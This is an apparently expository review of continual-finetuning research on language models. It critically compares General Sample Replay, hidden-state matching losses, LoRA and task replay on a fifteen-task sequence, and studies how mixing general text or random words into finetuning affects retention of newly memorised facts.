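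Dynamic weighting keeps either loss from dominating the other, but it also makes the TM loss less tolerant. Halving the TM loss doubles its weight, so the weighted penalty stays as large as the next-token loss even when only a handful of activations are still outside their ranges. The ratio is also undefined when the TM loss is zero. In principle this happens at the start of the first task, when the model is still identical to the base model, so the code needs a safeguard.

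Zhang and colleagues call the dynamic weight experimental. The dynamic weight gave their best overall result in full-parameter finetuning, but a fixed weight of 1 worked better with LoRA.

### Batch insertion

The replay set is fixed at 1,000 texts, so its share of the training data depends on the size of the task. The smallest of the fifteen tasks, an inference dataset called CB, has 250 training examples, so replay makes up 80% of the mix. The largest, topic labelling with DBpedia, has 14,000, so replay makes up less than 7%. For much larger tasks, many batches (the groups of examples used for each weight update) would contain no general text. With 100,000 task examples and batches of 64, about half would have none.

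Batch insertion instead fixes the share of replay text in each batch. Zhang and colleagues include 4 replay texts in every batch of 64, or one for every 15 task examples. They draw the texts at random without repeats until they have used all 1,000, then start again.

| Examples in the task | Replay share, all 1,000 mixed in | Replay share, batch insertion | Replay texts per pass, batch insertion |
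|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 80% | 6.25% | 17 |
| 400 | 71% | 6.25% | 27 |
| 2,000 | 33% | 6.25% | 133 |
| 5,000 | 17% | 6.25% | 333 |
| 14,000 | 6.7% | 6.25% | 933 |

Insertion provides more replay than simple mixing only when a task has over 15,000 examples. None of the fifteen tasks is that large, so insertion reduced replay on every one. Over the whole sequence, it cut the number of times the model saw each text from 225 to about 56 in full-parameter finetuning. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from insertion, but because it also changed the total amount of replay, their comparison does not isolate the effect of having general text in every batch. They still recommend it for large datasets, where simple mixing would provide too little replay, but did not test it on any.

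### Why earlier tasks might benefit

Everything so far is aimed at general abilities, but Zhang and colleagues give two reasons to expect the earlier tasks to benefit too.

One argument is that a model with better general abilities overfits less, so its tasks conflict less. Overfitting changes the model in ways that suit only one dataset, and the next task may need to reverse those changes. Zhang and colleagues compare a model with good general abilities to a person whose good general education makes them better at specific jobs. This argument at least addresses forgetting, but they use it to motivate the experiment and don't derive it from the method.

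The other reason is that learning any task depends on the model's general knowledge. On its own, this explains why replay would help the model learn new tasks, but not why it would reduce forgetting of old ones. For replay to protect an old task this way, most of what the model needs for that task must be general knowledge it had before finetuning.

That assumption is partly right for the review task. One Yelp review calls a restaurant "Best BBQ in AZ", and the correct answer is "very positive". The base model can surely recognize this as praise, and replaying web pages may help preserve that ability. But the model also has to learn how Yelp reviewers distinguish "positive" from "very positive", and to answer with one of the five listed labels, because the scoring accepts only an exact match. General web pages, such as those about office space in Birmingham, are unlikely to help with either.

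The stored targets can't help either, because they come from the base model and contain no information about any finetuned task. They would be the same if the company had finetuned its model on legal contracts instead of restaurant reviews. In the work of Heo and colleagues, by contrast, the teacher had already learned the task that the student was being trained on.

Any protection for earlier tasks must therefore be indirect. The TM loss might preserve some of what the model learned earlier by limiting how far later training moves the weights. But if learning to grade reviews pushed some activations on web pages out of their original ranges, the loss would push them back, which works against that earlier task. The loss doesn't penalize changes that keep activations within their ranges, so it interferes less than L1 or L2 with what the model has learned. It also doesn't stop a later task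 from overwriting those changes, as long as the activations stay within range.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, make only the weak claim for GeRe, that it anchors abilities the model acquired in pretraining. Their own method replays prompts from the old tasks, with answers from the most recent version of the model. They argue that forgetting of an old task is limited by how much the model's predictions on that task's prompts change from one update to the next. GeRe constrains the model on general text instead, and it measures change from the base model rather than from the model that had just learned the task. It would protect the review task only if keeping activations in range on web pages also kept the model's answers on restaurant reviews stable.

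## What did the fifteen-task test of General Sample Replay show?

With full-parameter finetuning, the best version of General Sample Replay prevented most of the forgetting in a sequence of fifteen tasks. Most of the improvement came from the added constraint on the model's hidden states, and replaying general text alone helped little. LoRA without replay did almost as well as the best version.

Zhang and colleagues finetuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on fifteen public datasets, which cover

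- sentiment of reviews (Yelp, Amazon, IMDB and SST-2)
- topic labelling (DBpedia, AG News and Yahoo)
- natural language inference (MNLI, CB and RTE)
- causes and effects of everyday events (COPA)
- whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP)
- questions about a passage (MultiRC and BoolQ)
- whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (WiC).

Zhang and colleagues trained the model on the tasks in this order: Yelp, Amazon, MNLI, CB, COPA, QQP, RTE, IMDB, SST-2, DBpedia, AG News, Yahoo, MultiRC, BoolQ, WiC. They made 15 passes over each task's training data when finetuning all parameters and 8 when using LoRA. After each task, they tested the model on MMLU and on every task it had learned so far.

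The fifteen-task test also included O-LoRA, a method designed to protect earlier tasks without replay, which Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023). O-LoRA gives each task its own pair of low-rank matrices, freezes the pairs from earlier tasks, and penalizes overlap between the new pair's directions and those of the earlier pairs.

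The MMLU and AP scores in the table are the published ones. The last two columns, L and F, are calculated using the earlier formulas and the accuracies Zhang and colleagues published for each task at each stage.

| Method | MMLU | AP | Just learned | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full-parameter finetuning** | | | | |
| No replay | 38.3 | 37.5 | 83.5 | 51.4 |
| General text, next-token loss | 50.5 | 39.3 | 84.1 | 45.3 |
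| … plus KL loss | 51.0 | 42.0 | 84.4 | 43.4 |
| … plus L1 loss, weight 1 | 54.9 | 66.9 | 83.9 | 13.1 |
| … plus L2 loss, weight 100 | 60.7 | 72.6 | 83.9 | 8.7 |
| … plus TM loss, dynamic weight | 60.8 | 74.5 | 83.9 | 6.7 |
| Multi-task training | | 81.0 | | |
| **LoRA** | | | | |
| No replay | 55.8 | 73.4 | 81.4 | 7.2 |
| General text, next-token loss | 58.7 | 75.5 | 81.3 | 4.8 |
| … plus TM loss, weight 1 | 65.3 | 75.1 | 82.5 | 5.0 |
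| … plus TM loss, weight 100 | 65.9 | 63.9 | 76.4 | 11.8 |
| O-LoRA | 55.9 | 73.7 | 80.5 | 5.9 |
| Multi-task training | | 80.3 | | |

The base model scored 66.5% on MMLU before any finetuning.

The published AP counts every test item equally, so the eight tasks with 7,600 test items each make up 86% of it, while CB, with 56 items, barely affects it. The last two columns count every task equally. Equal weighting would change AP slightly, to 35.5% without replay and 77.6% with the best TM loss under full-parameter finetuning. Under LoRA, the TM loss (77.8%) would score higher than plain text (76.8%), reversing their published order.

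Small differences in the table mean little, because the scores appear to come from a single run, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as averages of three. COPA has 100 test questions, so a single run's accuracy is always a whole percentage, while an average of three runs would often end in a third or two thirds. The reported COPA accuracy is a whole number at every stage of every experiment.

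### Better retention, mostly from the hidden-state constraint

Almost all of the rise in AP came from reduced forgetting. Under full-parameter finetuning, accuracy on a task right after training was between 83.5% and 84.4% for every method in the table, so the methods differed little in how well the model first learned each task. This is the best evidence in the test for the strong claim, because the model kept most of what it had learned even though the replayed web pages contained no examples from the earlier tasks.

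General text alone raised AP by less than two points, even though it raised MMLU by twelve. Accuracy on some tasks changed much more, in both directions. Adding general text raised final accuracy on IMDB reviews from 39.9% to 67.4% but lowered it on DBpedia from 83.8% to 42.8%.

One reason for the weak result may be that the model saw the same thousand texts too often. Zhang and colleagues found that plain replay and replay with KL loss reached a lower next-token loss on those texts than the hidden-state methods, yet scored worse on MMLU. A model that had memorized the texts without keeping the abilities they were meant to represent would show this pattern. Batch insertion, which showed the model each text about a quarter as often, raised MMLU to 55.6% and AP to 44.0% with next-token loss alone, but lowered AP from 42.0% to 35.5% when KL loss was included. Fresh text for each task might well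 work better than this fixed set, but the experiment did not include it.

Adding any form of hidden-state matching made a far bigger difference. With the L1 loss at a weight of 1, average forgetting fell from 45 points to 13. The looser TM loss did somewhat better than exact matching. Its AP was higher than the L2 loss's by 2.8 points at a weight of 1, 1.5 points at a weight of 100, and 3.5 points with dynamic weighting. With batch insertion and a weight of 100, however, the L2 loss scored slightly higher. Matching hidden states probably matters a lot in this setting, but the case for the TM loss in particular is much weaker.

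Preserving general capabilities seems to help the model across the task sequence less directly than Zhang and colleagues argue. Plain text with batch insertion gave an MMLU score of 55.6%, and the L1 loss at a weight of 1 gave nearly the same score, 54.9%, but AP was 44.0% with plain text and batch insertion and 66.9% with the L1 loss. Hidden-state matching must therefore have preserved something that MMLU does not measure, such as the tendency to answer each kind of question with one of its listed labels.

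### LoRA without replay

LoRA is a useful comparison because it restricts how the weights can change and needs no general text. Without replay, it reached an AP of 73.4%, 1.1 points below the best full-parameter result. Its average forgetting was 7.2 points, compared with 6.7. The LoRA model learned each task slightly less well, by about 2.5 points.

This suggests that hidden-state matching may work largely by limiting how much finetuning changes the model. If so, the content of the web pages contributes little to the protection, and the pages serve mainly as inputs for detecting and penalizing change. This remains a hypothesis, because Zhang and colleagues did not report how much the weights changed under each method. The comparison is also imperfect, because the LoRA runs used a different learning rate and about half as many passes over the data.

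General text seems to help general capabilities more than AP. On MMLU, LoRA without replay scored five points below the best full-parameter method, and adding general text and the TM loss brought it close to the base model's score. AP rose by only 2.1 points with plain text and 1.7 with the TM loss, and gains of this size in a single run could be partly due to chance.

The task-by-task scores also show why a weight of 100 on the TM loss lowered AP so much under LoRA. The heavier penalty kept the model from learning some tasks properly, so accuracy on BoolQ just after training was 70.7%, compared with 82.9% without replay. It also increased forgetting. Accuracy on Yahoo questions fell from 71.1% to 49.7%, compared with a drop of less than a point without replay. The two effects contributed about equally to the drop in AP relative to no replay.

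The extra forgetting suggests that a pull towards the base model can also undo finetuning. LoRA trains few weights, which may make it harder to keep the penalty low while preserving what the model has learned.

Under full-parameter finetuning, raising the weight from 1 to 100 increased AP from 70.3% to 74.1%. Average forgetting fell from 12.0 points to 6.5, but mean accuracy just after learning also fell, from 84.0% to 82.3%. Stronger protection for old knowledge therefore still made new tasks harder to learn, the usual trade-off that Zhang and colleagues suggest general text may avoid.

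### The drop after COPA

COPA, a small dataset early in the sequence with 400 training examples, provides the clearest example of how the methods differ. Most of the tasks include a line of options for the model to choose from, such as "neutral, entailment, contradiction", but in COPA the model chooses between sentences A and B without such a line.

In the run without replay, training on COPA cut accuracy on both MNLI and CB to zero. Both partly recovered with the next task, QQP, which included the line of options again. The table shows MNLI accuracy (%) through this part of the sequence.

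| Method | Before COPA | After COPA | After QQP | After RTE | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 82.3 | 0.0 | 52.6 | 61.4 | 0.5 |
| General text, next-token loss | 80.8 | 20.6 | 39.8 | 62.8 | 19.0 |
| … plus KL loss | 84.8 | 3.8 | 38.8 | 61.6 | 28.5 |
| … plus TM loss, dynamic weight | 85.1 | 85.2 | 76.8 | 62.6 | 62.4 |
| … the same with batch insertion | 83.0 | 7.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
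| LoRA, no replay | 81.2 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 68.1 | 69.3 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the collapse as spurious forgetting. They think COPA's format temporarily disrupted how the model followed the other instructions. The recovery after QQP supports this, because QQP contains no inference questions and uses different labels. The further recovery after RTE is harder to interpret, because RTE is an inference task and may have retaught part of the skill.

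The TM loss prevented this collapse completely with dynamic weighting but not with batch insertion, where MNLI accuracy fell to 7.2%. COPA is so small that insertion adds very little replay text, so nearly every example in a batch is a COPA question. The protection therefore seems to require a lot of general text relative to the new task, at least when that task has an unusual format. LoRA avoided most of the collapse without any general text.

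RTE caused a different problem, which lasted longer. Its instruction is the same as MNLI's, but it offers only two options, "contradiction" and "entailment". The answer to about a third of MNLI questions is "neutral", so a model that stopped giving that answer could get at most about two thirds of MNLI right. After RTE, none of the full-parameter runs in the table scored above 68% on MNLI again. These scores fit the explanation that the models may have stopped answering "neutral" well, but we can't confirm it because Zhang and colleagues do not break down the answers by label.

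The best full-parameter method did not prevent this loss. MNLI accuracy fell from 76.8% to 62.6% during RTE and was about the same at the end. Web pages are unlikely to help with this kind of conflict because nothing in them shows that "neutral" is still a valid answer, as a few stored MNLI examples would. But the loss need not be permanent. With LoRA and no replay, accuracy fell to 68.1% after RTE but returned to 79.1% after the next task, IMDB.

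MNLI, QQP and RTE, which all require comparing two pieces of text, account for more than half of the forgetting that remained with the best full-parameter method. Accuracy on IMDB, SST-2 and DBpedia fell by less than 1.5 points, so the average forgetting of 6.7 points is a poor guide to how much was forgotten on any particular task.

### How much depends on the last task

The final score is measured at a point when the weaker methods do especially badly. The table shows the published average accuracy (%) over the tasks learned so far at each of the last five stages.

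| Method | AG News | Yahoo | MultiRC | BoolQ | WiC (final AP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 66.3 | 45.4 | 60.1 | 56.7 | 37.5 |
| General text, next-token loss | 71.2 | 47.1 | 52.0 | 52.7 | 39.3 |
| … plus KL loss | 72.2 | 57.7 | 68.1 | 65.2 | 42.0 |
| … plus TM loss, dynamic weight | 78.0 | 74.1 | 76.0 | 76.6 | 74.5 |
| LoRA, no replay | 73.9 | 72.3 | 73.7 | 74.9 | 73.4 |

Before training on WiC, the model that replayed plain text was four points behind the model with no replay, and the model trained with the KL loss was clearly ahead of both. Training on WiC almost eliminated these differences, but the TM loss's advantage over no replay grew from 20 points to 37.

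Some of the damage from training on WiC is probably temporary. Without replay, accuracy on IMDB fell from 80.6% to 39.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing between "Good" and "Bad", so many of the wrong answers were probably not valid labels. Earlier in the sequence, training on Yahoo questions similarly cut accuracy on SST-2 from 92.7% to 55.5%, but it recovered to 93.8% after training on MultiRC.

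Preventing these drops has practical value because an answer in the wrong format is still a failure for the user. But it is a more modest achievement than protecting knowledge that would otherwise be lost, and a short reminder of the answer format might achieve much of the same result. The estimated benefit would also have been much smaller if the sequence had ended one task earlier.

### Higher learning rates

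Zhang and colleagues also compared no replay, plain text and the TM loss after raising the learning rate threefold for full-parameter finetuning and tenfold for LoRA. MMLU scores fell almost to the level of guessing without the TM loss but stayed relatively high with it. The researchers report a similar pattern for AP. A method that tolerates a range of learning rates needs less tuning.

A related test simulated excessive training by adding parts of the total weight change from the run without replay to each finished model. MMLU scores fell more slowly in the models trained with hidden-state matching. The test did not measure accuracy on the fifteen tasks, so it provides evidence only about general capabilities.

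Comparing General Sample Replay with a carefully tuned run without replay would be a harder test. The main full-parameter experiments already used a low learning rate, 0.000003. Marek and colleagues chose 0.00001 for their comparison of methods because they wanted a small rate that would minimize forgetting. But the best rate also depends on the model and the length of training, and Zhang and colleagues trained for a fixed 15 passes per task without using held-out data to decide when to stop. Fewer passes might have reduced forgetting with little loss of performance on the new tasks.

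### The missing comparisons

In one sequence of tasks, general text combined with hidden-state matching greatly reduced forgetting under full-parameter finetuning. The experiments don't establish Zhang and colleagues' broader claim that old task samples are unnecessary, because none of them replays old task samples for comparison.

The comparison with task replay is indirect and relies on O-LoRA. Wang and colleagues had reported that O-LoRA outperformed task replay on the same fifteen datasets, with an average accuracy of 69.6% compared with 54.2%. In Zhang and colleagues' own test, General Sample Replay with LoRA outperformed O-LoRA by 1.4 points, which they present as evidence that their method also has an advantage over task replay.

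Wang and colleagues' study differs too much from Zhang and colleagues' test to assume that O-LoRA's advantage over task replay carries over. Wang and colleagues used T5-large, an older model with about 770 million weights, and trained it for one pass over 1,000 examples per task. In their study, O-LoRA's average accuracy was 8.4 points higher than that of a version without the overlap penalty. In Zhang and colleagues' test, O-LoRA was only 0.3 points better than ordinary LoRA. Since its advantage over unprotected LoRA almost disappeared, its advantage over task replay may have shrunk too.

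By the same reasoning, LoRA without replay would also appear to beat task replay by a wide margin, because it scored almost as well as O-LoRA in the new setting. That would be strange, since its only protection against forgetting is LoRA itself.

Wang and colleagues' task replay may also have been a weak competitor. They describe it as finetuning the whole model with a memory buffer, but do not state the buffer's size. It scored 54.2%, far above the 7.4% they got from finetuning the whole model without replay, but below the 61.2% they got from new LoRA matrices for each task and no replay. In *SuRe*, Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) argue that studies of language models often underestimate task replay. They cite Wang and colleagues' paper as an example of a comparison in which the competing methods are given the boundaries between tasks but the replay method is not.

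Zhang and colleagues also did not test whether the general text matters at all. In every run with hidden-state matching, they applied it to the thousand general texts and also trained on those texts with next-token loss. They could have applied the same constraint to the current task's inputs, or directly penalized the distance between the weights and their original values. If either had worked as well, the benefit would come from restraining the model, and the general text would be unnecessary. This gap is particularly important because LoRA performed strongly without replay.

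The order of the tasks could matter too. Zhang and colleagues used only one order, whereas Wang and colleagues tried three orders of the same fifteen datasets. O-LoRA's accuracy in those three orders was 72.3%, 64.8% and 71.6%, and Zhang and colleagues later used the third. The 7.5-point range is larger than most of the differences between the stronger methods in the fifteen-task test. The COPA and WiC results also show how much a score can depend on which task comes next and where the sequence ends.

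Zhang and colleagues do not report the base model's accuracy on the fifteen tasks before finetuning. Llama-3.1-8B can probably already classify many film reviews as positive or negative, especially if the prompt includes a few examples of the answer format. A final accuracy of 82% on IMDB could therefore reflect ability the model had from the start, which a constraint towards the base model would preserve. The more relevant measure is how much of the improvement from finetuning survives. For example, a model that rises from 40% to 80% on a task and ends at 70% has kept three quarters of its improvement, but if it had started at 70%, it would have kept none.

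## Does general text protect newly learned facts?

Mixing general text into later finetuning protects newly learned facts well when the later finetuning teaches more facts. It is unreliable when the later finetuning is on chat, code or mathematics, where replaying a few of the earlier facts works much better.

New facts make a cleaner test than review grading or topic labelling. If the base model couldn't answer a question before finetuning, any accuracy that survives later training must come from that finetuning. New facts may also be more fragile. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that facts added by editing a model's weights survived later finetuning less well than facts the model already knew.

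### The two-stage test

Chen and colleagues ran the main experiments in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, which they first posted in 2024 and published in a journal in 2026. Llama-3-8B first memorises 2,000 unfamiliar facts until it answers every question correctly. It then trains on 2,000 examples from a second dataset, and the researchers ask the original questions again. They used three sets of facts:

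- key-value pairs, which are random strings (the value of key e6395973 is 8219acf2)
- PopQA, questions about people, places and works (the author of *New Lands* is Charles Fort)
- TriviaQA, quiz questions (David Soul comes from Chicago).

The second dataset contains either more facts (LAMA, EntityQA, WebQA or a further set of the same kind as the original facts) or mathematics problems (GSM8K or MATH), programming (EvolCode or APPS) or conversations (UltraChat). Chen and colleagues deliberately overfitted the model to the second dataset to cause as much forgetting as possible.

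The general text comes from Knowledge Pile, a large collection of informative passages from public sources. The model sees two passages for every ordinary training example. Each prompt gives the start of a passage, and the model is trained to complete it using next-token loss, without a reference model. For comparison, the researchers also mixed in strings of 50 random dictionary words, which the model had to repeat from the prompt.

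### General text during later training

The table shows the percentage of the original facts that the model still answered correctly at the end. Each figure is an average over all second-stage datasets of that kind. The text or random words went into the second stage only.

| Original facts | Second stage | No mixing | General text | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Other facts | 39.8 | 90.6 | 22.3 |
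| PopQA | Other facts | 47.0 | 86.4 | 31.2 |
| Key-value pairs | Other facts | 13.5 | 27.8 | 2.1 |
| TriviaQA | Chat, code or maths | 57.9 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| PopQA | Chat, code or maths | 58.4 | 72.2 | 65.6 |
| Key-value pairs | Chat, code or maths | 38.9 | 29.8 | 28.8 |

When the second stage taught other facts, general text prevented most of the forgetting on TriviaQA and PopQA. The largest gain came when the model learned TriviaQA and then LAMA, where retention of TriviaQA rose from 4.3% to 90.1%. Retention of key-value pairs improved less. It rose when the second stage was LAMA or EntityQA, but changed little or not at all when the second stage was WebQA or more key-value pairs.

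The content of the text matters here. The same number of random-word strings made forgetting worse on all three sets of facts, so general text can't be helping merely by adding training steps or diluting the new material.

General text might also protect old facts by keeping the model from learning the new ones. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy on the second dataset was above 95% whenever they used mixing, which would rule this out, but their detailed figures cover only runs with random words in the first stage.

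When the second stage trained on chat, code or mathematics, general text clearly helped only on PopQA. TriviaQA barely changed, and retention of the key-value pairs fell by nine points. Using next-token loss on text the model had not written may partly explain these results, because it also increased forgetting in the Verilog experiment by Marek and colleagues.

The damage can be only roughly predicted from whether the second dataset consists of facts. Without mixing, TriviaQA retention was 68.6% after training on WebQA, a fact dataset, but 9.4% after training on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of datasets also differ in other ways, which they did not control for.

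*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) provides better evidence that learning new facts is itself harmful. A model was finetuned on a mixture of facts it could already recall and facts it couldn't. As it learned the new facts, its accuracy on other facts it could already recall fell by about 15 points. When the researchers left the new facts out of the training data, accuracy stayed stable.

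### Mixing while the model memorises the facts

A developer can also add text earlier, while the model is learning the facts that need protection, but general text then has almost the opposite effect. The last column shows runs with random words in the first stage and general text in the second.

| Original facts | Second stage | No mixing | Random words early | General text early | Random words early, general text late |
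|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Other facts | 39.8 | 51.0 | 8.8 | 88.9 |
| PopQA | Other facts | 47.0 | 53.7 | 17.5 | 84.9 |
| Key-value pairs | Other facts | 13.5 | 28.8 | 8.4 | 53.2 |
| TriviaQA | Chat, code or maths | 57.9 | 68.3 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| PopQA | Chat, code or maths | 58.4 | 72.2 | 82.2 | 73.8 |
| Key-value pairs | Chat, code or maths | 38.9 | 77.9 | 52.2 | 60.8 |

Early general text made the model forget more when the second stage taught other facts, and less when it didn't. Early random words helped in all six cases, and they doubled the retention of key-value pairs after a second stage of chat, code or mathematics. Random words contain no general knowledge to preserve, so this benefit must come from a change in how the model learns the facts.

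One set of results suggests what that change might be. After memorising key-value pairs without mixing, the model learned only 5.4% of the APPS programming examples when trained directly on them. With random words mixed into the first stage, it learned 98.1%. Without mixing, it also learned 74.1% of the MATH examples, 87.3% of GSM8K, and over 95% of LAMA, EntityQA and WebQA. Memorising only random strings therefore seems to hinder later training on code and, to a lesser extent, mathematics, but not on other facts. Adding random words to the first stage almost completely prevented this.

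*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) also finds that how a model first learns material affects how well it retains that material later. Models were pretrained with varying amounts of music-related text, then finetuned on such text and afterwards on chemistry. The more music text the pretraining data contained, the less of the music text the model forgot during chemistry finetuning.

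Chen and colleagues conclude that mixing at both stages beats mixing at one, but it did so only for key-value pairs followed by other facts. In the other five rows, one of the single-stage recipes did better, by 1.5 to 17 points. Mixing at both stages still beat no mixing in every row, so it is a reasonable default for someone who wants a single recipe.

Developers can follow a better rule because they know what they are training on at each stage, even if they don't know what will come next. They can add random words whenever the model memorises facts it needs to keep, and add general text to a later stage only if that stage also teaches facts. Chen and colleagues followed this rule in a three-stage test, in which the model memorised key-value pairs, then trained on WebQA or UltraChat, and then on EntityQA or MATH. In every combination, retention was at least 30 points higher with mixing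 than without it. They did not repeat the test with PopQA or TriviaQA.

The passages can be short. Text longer than about 50 words brought no further gain on key-value pairs, and longer strings of random words reduced retention. The share of text matters more in the second stage than in the first, where the model tolerated larger amounts and sometimes benefited from them.

### A gentler starting point

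The gains are much smaller in a model that forgets less to begin with. Chen and colleagues repeated the two-stage test on Mistral-7B, another open model, with random words early and general text late. The averages for other facts exclude runs whose second stage trained on more facts of the same kind.

| Original facts | Second stage | No mixing | Mixing at both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Other facts | 83.2 | 80.5 |
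| PopQA | Other facts | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| Key-value pairs | Other facts | 15.0 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA | Chat, code or maths | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| PopQA | Chat, code or maths | 96.8 | 91.7 |
| Key-value pairs | Chat, code or maths | 16.8 | 57.0 |

Mixing still helped a lot with random strings. On the two sets of real facts, it helped in one case, made no difference in another and did slight harm in the other two. The Mistral runs used a learning rate of 0.00001, a fifth of the 0.00005 used in the Llama runs. We can't separate the effect of the rate from that of the model, but Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that a lower rate would have reduced the forgetting in Llama too. The very large Llama gains may partly reflect a setup that caused unnecessary forgetting.

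As in the fifteen-task test, a method that restricts which weights can change, in this case LoRA, did nearly as well as one that adds text. After training on LAMA, EntityQA or WebQA, Llama with LoRA retained 57.8% of the key-value pairs, 82.4% of PopQA and 83.4% of TriviaQA, compared with 67.4%, 85.7% and 88.4% for mixing at both stages. A KL penalty that kept the model's predictions near those of the original model barely helped, with TriviaQA retention of 38.9% compared with 37.8% for no protection.

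Mixing did not preserve general capabilities in these experiments. Models trained without it scored between 17.5% and 19.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and models trained with it scored between 21.5% and 27.0%. Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative, scores 66.5% before finetuning. So a model can retain nearly 90% of its new trivia while scoring no better than guessing on MMLU. This weakens the argument behind General Sample Replay, because preserved general capabilities can't be what protected these facts.

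### Replaying some of the old facts

Chen and colleagues also tested task replay by adding 1%, 5% or 10% of the original facts to the second stage. They conclude that mixing works better than replay, but their tables support this only when the second stage teaches other facts.

The next table averages their results over the second-stage datasets that both experiments used. The last column gives the result of the best of the five mixing recipes in each row. This favours mixing, because a developer would not know in advance which recipe would work best.

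| Original facts | Second stage | No replay | 1% of old facts | 10% of old facts | Best mixing recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Other facts | 44.3 | 43.8 | 57.8 | 90.5 |
| PopQA | Other facts | 52.9 | 51.1 | 64.8 | 86.4 |
| Key-value pairs | Other facts | 17.9 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 67.4 |
| TriviaQA | Chat, code or maths | 71.4 | 81.8 | 94.4 | 77.8 |
| PopQA | Chat, code or maths | 64.9 | 92.7 | 96.0 | 82.2 |
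| Key-value pairs | Chat, code or maths | 40.1 | 73.9 | 83.9 | 77.9 |

For key-value pairs followed by other facts, mixing at both stages scores 67.4% here, compared with an average of 53.2% in the earlier table. The earlier average is lower because it includes runs whose second stage was more key-value pairs, the hardest case, which the replay experiment left out. When both methods are compared on the same second stages, mixing beats 10% replay by 26 points, not the 12 points obtained from the earlier average.

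When the second stage was chat, code or mathematics, 10% replay beat every mixing recipe on all three sets of facts, even though it used only 200 old facts and mixing added about 4,000 passages to each stage that used it. A fair test would compare equal amounts, and more replay might well close the gap in the other rows. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), where old material made up half of each new task's training data, a model kept 84.8% of its recall of the first set of facts after five updates, compared with 19.3% without replay.

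Replaying only 1% of the 2,000 key-value pairs (20 pairs) raised retention from 40.1% to 73.9% after finetuning on chat, code or mathematics. The pairs are random, so practising 20 of them can't teach the model anything about the other 1,980. So even without replay, the model must still have stored hundreds of pairs that it failed to recall, which is spurious forgetting.

The same reminder did not help with TriviaQA or PopQA when the second stage taught other facts. That stage already consists of questions with short answers, so the model hardly needs reminding of that format. Something else must cause the forgetting here, and general text prevents it better than a few old facts do.

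These comparisons are noisy. Chen and colleagues published two sets of results for what appears to be the same condition, with neither mixing nor replay. Retention of TriviaQA after GSM8K is 9.4% in one set and 57.6% in the other, and average TriviaQA retention after chat, code or mathematics differs by 13.5 points between them. The largest effects are too big for this noise to explain, but a ten-point difference in the lower half of either comparison could easily be chance.

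### Could the text contain the answers?

The gains on key-value pairs can't come from general text that mentions the facts, because no web page contains the value of an invented key. For PopQA and TriviaQA, Chen and colleagues extracted the names in each question and answer, then looked for passages that contained them together. The overlap was below 1.3%, and about 0.1% when they counted only names of people, products and organisations. Even these figures overstate how often the facts appear, because a passage can mention Russia, Ukraine and Europe without stating which country is the second largest in Europe.

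The source of the text made little difference either. FineWeb, a collection of ordinary web pages, and a collection of scientific papers protected key-value pairs about as well as Knowledge Pile did.

The scientific papers did best in a related test on facts the model already knew before any finetuning. Chen and colleagues trained Llama directly on the second dataset and measured how many known TriviaQA facts it could still answer. When the second dataset contained other facts, the model still answered an average of 25.9% without mixing, 54.6% with Knowledge Pile, 55.6% with FineWeb and 63.0% with scientific papers. Papers about polynomials and Banach spaces are unlikely to contain the answers to quiz questions, so overlap between the mixed-in text and the test facts probably isn't the main reason for the gain.

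The earlier weakness also appears in this test. After finetuning on chat, code or mathematics, replaying Knowledge Pile cut retention of the known TriviaQA facts from 36.6% to 18.1%, and replaying the other two sources also reduced it. The pattern therefore does not depend on whether the model learned the facts in pretraining or in finetuning.

Mixing might also protect only the answer to one fixed question. Chen and colleagues asked models that had memorised key-value pairs a slightly harder question, which named two keys and asked for the value of the first. After training on other facts, the models answered 0.7% of these questions correctly without mixing and 11.2% with mixing at both stages. After training on chat, code or mathematics, mixing in random words early raised the score from 8.6% to 29.1%. The scores of 11.2% and 29.1% are far below the 53.2% and 77.9% that the same recipes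 achieved on the original questions, which means that much of what mixing protected was a response to a particular prompt.

### Where the model stores the facts

Chen and colleagues think that mixing changes where the model stores its facts. The model has 32 layers, each of which passes its hidden states to the next. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden state at each layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. For 100 facts, they recorded the first layer at which the correct answer was among the ten most likely tokens.

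With mixing at both stages, the answer appeared at an earlier layer on average (25.9 rather than 26.8 for key-value pairs, 22.1 rather than 23.5 for PopQA, and 22.6 rather than 24.2 for TriviaQA). Chen and colleagues also report that the facts were spread over a wider range of layers. They argue that later training is less likely to disturb facts stored in earlier and more varied layers. They think early mixing makes the model more likely to store facts this way, while late mixing reduces conflict between new updates and old facts.

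This evidence is weak. The shifts are small, between 0.9 and 1.6 layers, and the wider spread is clear only for key-value pairs. Even there, the published standard deviation of 21.6 is too large to be in layers, because values between 0 and 32 cannot have a standard deviation above about 16.

The comparison also has a more basic flaw, which is that the model with mixing remembered far more of the facts (80% of the key-value pairs compared with 40.6%). An answer that a model has forgotten tends to appear late or not at all, so an earlier average could be a result of better memory rather than its cause. Comparing only the facts that both models still remembered would help to settle this. The logit lens shows where an answer becomes readable, which need not be where the model stores it. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) looks at the type of layer instead of its depth, and suggests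 that finetuning on new facts mostly alters memories in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

A different explanation is that later facts hide the old ones without moving or erasing them. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small language model on invented biographies of two groups of people whose details, such as hometowns, came from separate sets. They then taught the model about new people whose details all came from the second group's set. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

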